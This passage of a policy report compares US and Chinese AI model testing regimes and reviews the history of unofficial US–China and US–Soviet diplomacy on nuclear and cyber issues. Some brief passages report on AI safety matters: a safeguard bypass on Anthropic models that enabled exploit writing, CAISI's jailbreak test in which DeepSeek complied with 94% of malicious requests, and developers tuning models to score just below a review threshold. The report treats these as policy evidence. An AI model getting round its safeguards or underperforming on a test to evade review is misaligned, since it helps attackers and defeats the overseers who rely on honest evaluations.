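The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for AI models.

A May draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing a few hours before the ceremony. Sheehan's *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) quotes his explanation that the United States was leading China and that nothing should "get in the way of that lead".

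The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, they had met the deadline. But CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. Foreign governments could read the order but not the terms on which companies were taking part.

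At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed a separate accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### Export rules on Anthropic's models

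Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to obtain a licence (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

- 12 June: the department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reported a way round the models' safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide.
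- 26 June: the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies, which could use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

The controls lasted 18 days. They applied to foreigners in general, not just to China, but they showed Chinese officials how quickly the US government could restrict a model under a supposedly voluntary system.

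### Bills that would make checks compulsory

Several bills in Congress would replace voluntary checks with legal duties.

| Bill | Main duty | Who would check | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Risk plans, audits and incident reports | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | House, 23 July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Full access to the most powerful models before release | NSA | House, 18 September 2026 |
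| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Testing before a powerful model goes on sale | Energy Department | Senate, 2025 |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter requirements for larger companies. All developers covered would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also have to register and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion, would have to open their records and systems to a licensed verification organisation, which would report to the government at least every six months, including on models used only internally.

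A Chinese reader would notice two exceptions. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the audits would not cover what the NSA or the armed forces do with a model. A developer could also delay the public report on a model it deploys confidentially for national security reasons.

The American AI Security Act deals more directly with testing. According to Mills, it would have the NSA examine models for their possible use in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Department's programme in the third bill would be mandatory for developers above a set level of compute.

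Senators were negotiating a law that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two months later, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus, but *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) still described the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI.

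### China's filing rules

The most important Chinese rule is a 2023 regulation on generative AI, written after the release of ChatGPT. Before a company offers a model to the Chinese public, it has to assess the model's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

The company asks its model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, including subversion of state power and age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be "correct", Sheehan writes, and the company has to screen its training data in a similar way. A technical standard from 2024 adds that a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult.

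The filing test does not measure whether a model can break into a network, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The regulation also does not apply to models that a company uses internally and never offers to the public.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control, and it grades risks by severity. The national cybersecurity standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre issued it on 15 September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. But the framework is guidance, and companies do not have to pass a test based on it.

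### Five readings of the American rules

A Chinese analyst could interpret the American rules in at least five ways.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | The order also sets up a centre for fixing software flaws and offers defensive tools to hospitals, banks and utilities | Companies can decline to take part |
| Selection of weapons | The NSA sets the threshold, and its director also heads US Cyber Command | Access before release lasts at most 30 days, with limits on how the government can use the model |
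| Trade barrier | The June letter cut off foreign users | The controls also hit Anthropic's American customers, and the government soon lifted them |
| Political control | The White House removed CAISI's head over past work for Anthropic, and officials paused its reports | The benchmark measures hacking ability, not opinions |
| Sign of a hidden lead | The government and its partners see some models before the public does | A threshold can be set before any model reaches it |

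The safety and weapons readings have the most support, and both may be true. A test that shows a model is good at finding flaws helps the NSA with both its jobs, defence and spying. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump also signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. A Chinese analyst could conclude from public information that the US government wants to use these models as well as guard against them.

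The evidence for a hidden lead is weaker. American companies do keep stronger models in reserve, but the order would look much the same if they only expected to build such models.

### Five readings of the Chinese rules

The same five interpretations are open to an American analyst.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | Framework 2.0 covers weapons and loss of control, and other rules address psychological harm to users | The compulsory test does not measure dangerous capabilities |
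| Selection of weapons | The Chinese military has teams that watch for useful commercial breakthroughs | Those teams work through a separate channel, and the filing test measures answers, not hacking |
| Trade barrier | A foreign chatbot would have to pass the same political test to enter the market | The rules also delayed Chinese companies |
| Political control | The test includes questions on subversion, and the head of the CAC is a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department | Some questions cover ordinary social harms, such as discrimination |
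| Sign of a hidden lead | A company can keep a strong internal model without filing it | Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models |

The filing test's main purpose is political control, but American officials who conclude that the Chinese government cares only about censorship will miss the overlap between Framework 2.0 and their own concerns. China has no compulsory test for dangerous capabilities, and officials could also mistake this for a sign that it tests for them in secret. Asia Society found no sign that Chinese technical institutes have the links with security agencies needed to test models in classified conditions, though such links would be hard to see from outside.

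### What secrecy should do to a rival's belief

Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States has hostile intent, and a 90% chance that a hostile United States would run a visible but classified testing programme. If the analyst then learns that such a programme exists, how much to revise the 10% estimate depends on how likely a purely defensive government would be to run one too.

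If a defensive government would also classify its tests 60% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

If a defensive government would do so only 20% of the time, the result is 33%. The programme is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the analyst's opinion of how defensive governments behave.

An analyst has good reasons to choose the higher figure for the tests themselves. The nuclear tests of Anthropic's models are meant to stop weapons from spreading, but they are secret because the questions could help someone build a bomb. Questions about cyberattacks can be dangerous for the same reason. It is harder to explain why the August framework is unpublished, since the US government could describe what companies have agreed to without revealing any test questions. A suspicious analyst therefore has more reason to use the lower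 figure.

The calculation assumes that a programme is either hostile or defensive. When an agency handles both attack and defence, the analyst would do better to ask whether the tests make an attack on China more likely. The fact that the tests exist is little evidence either way.

### What each side has said

The Foreign Ministry's protest in March 2026 and the state security minister's remarks in September were about American cyber capabilities, not the June order. Any claim that Chinese officials see the NSA benchmark as a way to choose weapons is therefore conjecture.

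Chinese researchers have spoken more directly about testing, arguing, according to Asia Society, that no one can properly assess a system's safety without access to it. US officials can easily take this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Asia Society also thinks that close cooperation between the US government and AI companies reinforces a belief in Beijing that the companies are becoming part of the American security apparatus. This is Asia Society's own judgement of Chinese opinion, though the Foreign Ministry's protest in March is consistent with it.

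On the American side, Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says China's AI regulations have been the world's most extensive and burdensome over the past four years, and that the 2023 rules were mainly about censorship. Under the filing system, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Yet Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones during the same period. Sheehan does not credit the rules for this, but argues that it disproves the claim that regulation must make a country fall behind. Chinese regulators also learned much more about the technology through years of meetings with companies.

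Sheehan writes that American opponents of regulation often invoke competition with China. Trump did so when he explained why he had cancelled the first signing. A Chinese official who heard that explanation could reasonably think that the United States will test its models only as far as testing does not slow their development.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI can test many Chinese models without asking permission, because their developers publish the weights. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The American models performed better overall, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. When the testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often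 the models repeated Chinese government narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. This made the evaluation easy to see as a sales pitch for American AI. The evaluation also covered political narratives, so an American government body was grading a chatbot's politics. Americans criticise the Chinese filing test for the same thing, although CAISI was not deciding whether DeepSeek could release its models.

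The results on safeguards are more useful than officials' presentation of them. A Chinese laboratory with the same weights could repeat the test and check the 94% figure. It could not repeat the tests of closed American models, because their weights are secret. CAISI therefore gives the US government a partial view of Chinese models, while Chinese institutes have no equivalent view of American ones. The reported pause in June made this imbalance worse by stopping one of the few American products that Chinese specialists could check.

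Asia Society also sees a problem for talks. CAISI has the expertise needed for a serious discussion, but its links to sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese companies make it an awkward partner for Chinese officials.

### Published thresholds

The US government could reduce suspicion by publishing the level of capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model". Chinese analysts would then know what the programme was meant to find, and American developers would know when to expect a review.

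The main objection to a cyber threshold is that it could reveal offensive knowledge. If the government published its test tasks, attackers would learn which techniques it considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Even a list of which models had passed or failed would reveal information, because Chinese specialists could test a released model that fell below the threshold and learn which capabilities the NSA considers unremarkable.

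Much of this danger comes from publishing details of the tests. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk partly by its results, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion, and an attacker learns nothing from that definition. The NSA could describe its threshold in similar terms, such as the ability to take over a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the tasks and scores secret. This would lower suspicion only a little, because Chinese officials would still have no proof that the NSA used its published threshold.

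The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge which models meet it. It proposes independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The criteria would also help foreign readers tell whether a partner was a hospital network or a weapons contractor. The assessors would reassure Chinese officials less, because under the proposal the US Defense Department would appoint them.

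### Advance notice, briefings and parallel rules

Advance notice is most useful before an event that the other government will see anyway. When Anthropic's models disappeared worldwide in June 2026, foreign officials might have wondered whether the company had suffered an accident or the US government had taken the models for its own use. Washington could have explained in a short message that the restriction was about a flaw in the safeguards and would probably be temporary. The models' return would later have supported that explanation. But the message would also have revealed the flaw to a rival before Anthropic had fixed it.

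Briefings could answer questions that a published rule leaves open, but the people who know most about testing often have little authority. CAISI can explain how it evaluates a model but does not control the NSA's threshold, and Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency such as the NSA would be a natural participant in the first talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry would have a similar problem, because it represents China abroad but cannot direct the CAC or the armed forces. A briefing on published evaluations and the filing system is therefore easier to arrange than one on classified tests.

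Parallel rules would have each country require similar tests under its own laws. The FRONTIER Act and Framework 2.0 already share several concerns:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model

The two countries' testing rules differ in legal force, since one is a bill and the other is guidance. If both governments required companies to test for the same dangers, each would find it easier to recognise the other's rules as a safety measure, but neither could be sure that the other enforced its rules as strictly.

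### Binding rules as a costly signal

Domestic rules could also make a rival less suspicious. A signal of peaceful aims is credible when a government with hostile aims would lose more by sending it than a peaceful one would. A government racing for a decisive advantage should be especially reluctant to delay its own companies, so a law that really slowed them would be evidence of restraint.

Suppose a defensive government would pass such a law 50% of the time and a hostile one 20% of the time. A Chinese analyst who put the chance of hostile intent at 14% after learning of the classified tests would lower it to about 6% after seeing the law. An analyst who started at 33% would drop to about 17%. These figures are invented, but the estimate would fall whenever a hostile government would be less willing than a defensive one to accept the law.

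Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can accept a loss immediately, or it can tie its hands so that breaking a promise later would hurt it. A delay before each release is a signal of the first kind. The FRONTIER Act would also tie the government's hands somewhat, because it would set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, and Congress would have to repeal the law to remove them.

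Executive orders constrain a government much less. President Biden signed an earlier order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Order 14409 is weaker still because companies can ignore it. The "morally binding" accord carries no legal penalty. Chinese officials have little reason to treat either the order or the accord as proof of restraint.

China's filing rules delayed some companies by months and led others to leave the market. The government accepted this mainly to control information. The rules are therefore good evidence that it will slow its companies to protect its political system, but much weaker evidence that it would slow them to avoid a dangerous military or cyber capability.

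A binding law's requirements also matter. The FRONTIER Act would restrain large developers and give foreign readers access to published risk plans and audit summaries, but it would not restrict the US government's own uses of AI. The American AI Security Act could also delay releases, but it would give the NSA full access to the most powerful American models before anyone else could use them. Beijing might see this law more as a guaranteed supply of new cyber tools than as restraint.

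## Unofficial diplomacy in earlier technology disputes

American experts began discussing nuclear weapons privately with Soviet colleagues in the 1950s and with Chinese colleagues in the 1980s, often meeting while their governments were barely speaking. Around 2009 they began similar talks with Chinese experts on hacking. The participants could not commit their governments, but some meetings produced a shared vocabulary, scientific data or ideas that negotiators later used. Their influence is hard to measure because officials were often working on the same problems at the same time.

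### How an unofficial dialogue works

The best-documented example of unofficial diplomacy between the United States and China over an earlier technology is a series of Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons, held in Beijing and Hawaii from 2004 to 2019.

1. Convening and paying: the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, spent about $5 million on 22 meetings, or roughly $230,000 each, according to Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*. American think tanks, mainly the Pacific Forum in Honolulu, organised the talks with a Chinese foundation that former military officers had set up. Private foundations pay for many other dialogues.
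2. Choosing participants: organisers want people whom officials will listen to but who can question official positions, so they often invite retired generals and ambassadors. The American organisers consulted the State and Defense Departments beforehand about timing, subjects and messages. Chinese participants said they held coordination sessions before meetings, according to Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*.
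3. Agreeing on quotation: many dialogues use the Chatham House Rule. As RFF's *Chatham House Rule* explains, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. Pugwash (2019) followed a similar practice at a meeting on arms control in Shanghai and did not seek a consensus.
4. Writing it down: for the nuclear talks, the two sides agreed on a short news release, and the American organisers published summaries of many rounds.
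5. Telling officials: after the meetings, the organisers briefed government staffs in Washington and the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear weapons.

Participants in unofficial talks also bring ideas into government when they take jobs there. Some negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had taken part in earlier unofficial talks, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015).

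Follow-up to unofficial dialogues is often weak. American participants told Wheeler that one round seldom built on the last and that even modest ideas seldom led to government action. A survey counted 269 such dialogues in the Asia-Pacific region in 2008, on subjects from security to disaster relief, and no one in the US government kept track of them all.

### What officials in the room change

Serving officials can use a Track 1.5 meeting to try out an idea before their government adopts it and to hear how a policy looks from the other side. The United States Institute of Peace adds that such meetings give officials a way to keep talking if formal negotiations break down. But it notes that experts sometimes speak more openly, and are more likely to get past an impasse, when no officials are present.

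Officers from the Chinese missile force did not attend the first few rounds of the nuclear talks. In the late 2000s they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, but later they sat at the table and presented papers. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, considered the officers' participation one of the main benefits of the talks, because Americans had few other chances to meet them. Chinese participants spoke more freely in small groups and role-playing exercises than in full sessions.

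Unofficial diplomacy involves a trade-off that specialists call the "autonomy dilemma". People close to a government can easily pass ideas to officials but tend to think like them, while independent people may have better ideas that no official hears.

### Pugwash and the science academies

Twenty-two scientists and scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, which became the first of a long series. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend, which also meant they could report to it afterwards.

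The clearest example of a Pugwash idea reaching a government dates from 1962. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to check for secret underground nuclear tests, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that could record ground vibrations without foreign staff. In December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, so their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

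Pugwash probably deserves credit for getting a technical compromise to the Soviet leadership quickly, but less credit for the treaty. Official experts had been designing seismic networks since 1958, and *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) points out that the two governments did little to reduce nuclear risks until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them.

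During the 1960s, American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when American leaders made it in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. By then many Soviet scientists had accepted the argument. The Soviet government also had a practical reason to sign, since its own defences worked poorly and the United States had started to build better ones.

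Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. By then the American and Soviet science academies had also held talks on arms control, and in 1988 the American academy began a series with Chinese scientists. Hu Side, who chaired the Chinese group, had run the organisation that develops China's nuclear weapons. In 2006 the two groups began a modest project that had no official counterpart, an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, which they published in both capitals in 2008.

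The influence of unofficial dialogues on treaties is harder to isolate. Li (2011), a physicist who served on China's delegation to the test-ban negotiations from 1994 to 1996, says that nuclear dialogues with Americans proved important there, but this judgement covers both official and unofficial talks.

### The seismic stations of 1986

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed placing seismometers near the main nuclear test sites in the United States and the Soviet Union. Seismometers record ground vibrations and are the main tool for detecting an underground explosion and estimating its yield, the energy it releases. The Soviet Union had never allowed foreigners to take such measurements on its soil.

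*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes how fast the project moved. Cochran had negotiated the agreement for the NRDC.

- 22 May: the NRDC made its proposal at a workshop in Moscow.
- 28 May: the Soviet Academy of Sciences, having obtained its government's approval, signed the agreement.
- June: the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an American export licence.
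- 9 July: American and Soviet seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan.
- End of August: three stations were running, each about 200 km from the test site.

The project was private on the American side, but the Soviet leadership formally backed it in a decision of 9 July 1986, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, and told the Foreign Ministry to inform the American government.

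Both governments then limited the work. The Soviet Union, which had suspended its nuclear tests in 1985, resumed them in February 1987 and from then on required the scientists to switch off their stations around each test. A military officer flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and another official came the day after to allow a restart. Because of delays in getting the crews back, the stations were off about half the time in the first weeks. The project could still serve its purpose of showing that scientists could detect secret tests, since the NRDC knew from each order to switch off that an announced test was coming.

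The Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* reports that the Reagan administration was sceptical of the project at first but did not openly oppose it. The administration later limited the Soviet seismologists' visas to seven days and barred them from visiting the planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred method for measuring yield. The seismologists refused and stayed in California, where they helped choose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

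#### What the stations measured

The stations in Kazakhstan recorded earthquakes, industrial explosions and American tests in Nevada. These records helped with a dispute over whether the Soviet Union had broken a 1974 treaty limit of 150 kilotons per test.

Seismologists estimate yield from the strength of the waves that reach a distant station. A common formula is

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude of the waves, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the site. The rock deep below the Kazakh site weakens waves less than the rock below Nevada, so a Soviet test produced a higher m than an American test of the same size. If b is 0.75 and the difference in m is 0.3, an analyst who uses the Nevada formula will overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of

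10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5

A legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 250.

The new stations offered a way to measure this difference. The US government knew the true yields of its own tests, and a wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does travelling the other way. Researchers could therefore use recordings made in Kazakhstan of American tests to correct their estimates of Soviet yields. Cochran reported that the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance. Other researchers had already reached that conclusion from distant recordings, so the stations added evidence for an existing correction.

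The data also helped show whether a future treaty could be verified. A group of seismologists had calculated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on all tests above one kiloton, even if the tester muffled the explosion in a large underground cavity. They assumed that seismically quiet sites existed and that high-frequency waves travelled well through the region's rock. The first recordings were consistent with both assumptions.

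#### How much the project changed

The project produced measurements inside the Soviet Union two years before the governments' own joint experiment in 1988, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In a Russian study of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with restarting stalled negotiations. The timing is at least consistent with this. *It's Encouraging*, in the Los Angeles Times, noted that Soviet approval came shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss how to verify a test ban.

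But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had said before the NRDC's proposal that verification would not be an obstacle to a test ban, and the Soviet government accepted foreign inspections in other agreements soon afterwards. Official measurements would probably have followed within a few years without the project. The project made them happen sooner and made it harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never allow them. It did not achieve the ban its organisers wanted, and the United States continued testing until 1992.

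### The CSIS–CICIR cyber talks and the 2015 commitment

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, began a series of cyber talks with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) in 2009, according to the joint statement reproduced in Lawfare's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, although CSIS (2011) gives 2010. Officials and academics from both countries attended the talks. CICIR is reportedly affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

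Participants in unofficial U.S.-China cyber talks discussed rules for state behaviour, the use of force online and communication in a crisis. They also worked through scenarios, describing how their governments might respond to a cyberattack and what help they would expect from other countries, according to CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue*. But *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012) reported that, as of August 2012, they had not agreed on any limits to cyber-espionage.

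In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five members of the Chinese military for hacking American companies, and China suspended the official working group on cyber issues. The two governments did not formally discuss the subject again until late 2015, though they had some quiet contact, according to The Diplomat (2016). A high-level official meeting in June 2015 produced a list of 127 outcomes, but none was an agreement on cyberspace (Segal 2015). The unofficial series outlasted the suspension.

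Three months later, during a state visit to Washington, Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The commitment did not cover spying for national security.

Official pressure explains the timing of the commitment better than the unofficial talks do. In August 2015, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. Shortly before his own visit, Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of negotiations. The CSIS–CICIR talks may have helped officials understand each other's terms, but there is no sign that the talks produced the commitment.

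#### Whether theft fell

Security experts reported less Chinese state-sponsored hacking of American companies in the months after the commitment, according to EastWest Institute's *China-U.S. Relations in Cyberspace*. They also saw that Chinese hackers had gotten better at covering their tracks, so part of the apparent decline may have been hacking that went undetected.

The decline also began too early for the commitment to have started it. The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it followed had dropped by about 90% since mid-2014, which was more than a year before the commitment and soon after the indictments. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption in them, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. The commitment may still have kept the numbers low for a while.

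#### Why the commitment decayed

By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. That December, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing data from dozens of companies and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls the commitment short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge. If hackers copy a jet engine design from an American company and the Chinese air force uses it, the theft may count as ordinary spying, which the commitment allowed. The same theft breaks the commitment if a Chinese manufacturer receives the design. Investigators can often trace the break-in but seldom see where the files go next.

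Worsening relations also left the Chinese government with less to gain from complying. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on China partly because of technology theft. The unofficial talks continued, and *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) describes a round held in November 2017. But the participants could not enforce a promise between presidents.

### The nuclear talks in Beijing and Hawaii

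The US government began the unofficial nuclear talks with China because it knew little about Chinese nuclear policy and had almost no official meetings on the subject. It also hoped the talks would lead to official ones.

The participants spent the first four or five years largely on vocabulary. When Americans spoke of strengthening "deterrence", their Chinese counterparts heard a threat, because they associated the word with blackmail. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had a reason to use nuclear weapons first or start an arms race, but Chinese participants took it to cover the whole balance of power and suspected an attempt to stop China's rise.

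After that the talks became more informative. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general who contributed to Roberts's collection, recalls a detailed briefing by Hu Side on the modernisation of China's nuclear arsenal and an American briefing on how the United States and Russia verified their reductions. The Beijing meetings grew from 29 participants in 2004 to more than 80.

Americans also learned why an assurance they often repeated had failed. US officials said that their missile defences were too small to stop a large Chinese attack. Chinese experts replied that China planned only to retaliate with the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and that even a small defence might stop those. This insight came mostly from the unofficial talks, since officials had hardly any other place to hear it. But Roberts found that US policy did not change in response.

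Participants got less reliable information about China's future plans. Chinese experts repeatedly said that China would not seek as many weapons as the United States. The Pentagon later estimated that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. The experts may have accurately described the policy they knew, and the leadership may have changed it later or never told them its plans.

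According to Santoro and Gromoll, several Chinese participants in the later rounds suggested that China might accept "structured verification", meaning checks tied to a specific agreement, more easily than general demands for openness. This suggestion is useful for anyone designing checks on AI. The participants regarded secrecy as protection for a smaller arsenal, and one compared American requests for openness to a guest asking to look in the closets.

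#### Why the talks lapsed

The unofficial talks never led to lasting official ones. President Bush and President Hu Jintao agreed in 2006 to start an official nuclear dialogue, but the two defence ministries held only one meeting of experts, in 2008. China postponed the next meeting after the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan.

The unofficial series then faltered. The Chinese organisers postponed the 2018 meeting in Beijing, and no officers from the missile force came to Hawaii in 2019. The US government formally ended the series in early 2020. Yao lists the reasons it gave:

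- The Chinese organisers had not responded adequately to requests for another Beijing meeting.
- China's growing and secretive arsenal required official talks.
- The unofficial talks had failed to bring official ones about.
- China was sending less senior people.

Yao blames the wider collapse in relations. The Chinese side had postponed the 2018 meeting because of new American sanctions on a department of the Chinese military and its head. Some Chinese participants also had trouble getting visas, and officials harassed several at American airports.

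Both explanations fit the record, but ending the talks did not produce what the US government wanted. The two governments held one official meeting on arms control in November 2023, and China suspended further meetings in July 2024, again over arms sales to Taiwan. Academics have kept meeting. Participants in a recent series hoped that Trump and Xi would discuss nuclear weapons in 2025, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026), but the two leaders focused on economic issues when they met that October.

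### Criticisms and replies

Critics of unofficial talks often start with who attends. Every Chinese institution that regularly joined the nuclear talks had some link to the country's national security organisations, according to Wheeler, and the same few Americans tended to return. People who choose this work may be unusually hopeful about it. In 2026 Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate possible subjects for an official dialogue. On nearly every subject, the participants thought progress more likely than the former officials did. The groups were small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the result is a reason to include experienced negotiators.

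Chinese participants' links to the state are usually given as the reason to meet them, and those links do help outsiders learn about official thinking. An independent scholar might be franker but could not explain what the missile force thinks. The links are less useful for influencing Beijing. By the mid-2010s, several well-connected Chinese participants favoured official nuclear talks, but their government still refused. One of them said that Beijing "was not listening to us".

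Another common complaint is that the meetings are repetitive. Chinese participants often began with a fixed list of objections to US policy, which Americans called "boilerplate", and Americans recited official positions too. According to Santoro and Gromoll, it took three to five years of meetings with many of the same people before participants began to speak more freely. After that, Chinese experts sometimes disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Repetition is therefore a strong objection to a single conference but a weaker one to a long series, though a funder has to pay for several years of repetitive meetings first.

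Both sides also use the talks to gather intelligence. Chinese participants pressed American speakers for technical details of missile defence and said little about China's own programme. The Pentagon paid for the nuclear talks to learn about Chinese strategy. Suspicion of spying can end an exchange, as it did in the late 1990s, when visits between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories stopped after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead secrets.

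Santoro and Gromoll reply that most of what the Americans disclosed was already public, and that they learned much that was not. For unofficial talks, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends ruling some subjects out in advance, asking for evidence of surprising claims, keeping governments informed and debriefing participants about what not to believe. These precautions work better for talks about policy than for talks about technical methods that are useful for both safety and attack, because an expert can reveal a lot by answering one good question.

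A government can also use unofficial talks to put off official ones. After years of American requests for an official nuclear dialogue, Chinese participants began to say that it was unnecessary because the unofficial one was going so well. Meanwhile, China kept improving its arsenal. David Santoro, who helped organise the unofficial dialogue, later argued in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that unofficial talks should work towards official ones and then support them.

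Delay is the most serious of these criticisms when a technology is changing quickly. But it applies only if the other government would have agreed to something better without the unofficial talks, and China's behaviour after 2020 suggests it would not have. Organisers can reduce the risk by committing a dialogue to produce something specific by a set date, as the NRDC and the Soviet Academy did with their three stations.

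Some officials object to unofficial talks of any kind. George Shultz, the US secretary of state from 1982 to 1989, feared that private visitors would confuse foreign governments about American policy, and more than once told diplomats to disown a private initiative. He saw more value in such talks after leaving office. Organisers can limit the confusion by telling both governments what they plan, but a government that knows about a project can obstruct it, as the Reagan administration did with the Soviet seismologists' visas.

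## Unofficial American and Chinese talks on AI

The American and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risks between May 2024 and September 2026, but unofficial ones continued. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The table covers five of the best-documented series.

| Series and conveners | Type | Began | Participants | Written output |
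|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security (Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University) | Track 2 | October 2019 | Scholars, former officials and retired officers | Two parallel glossaries, joint collections of essays |
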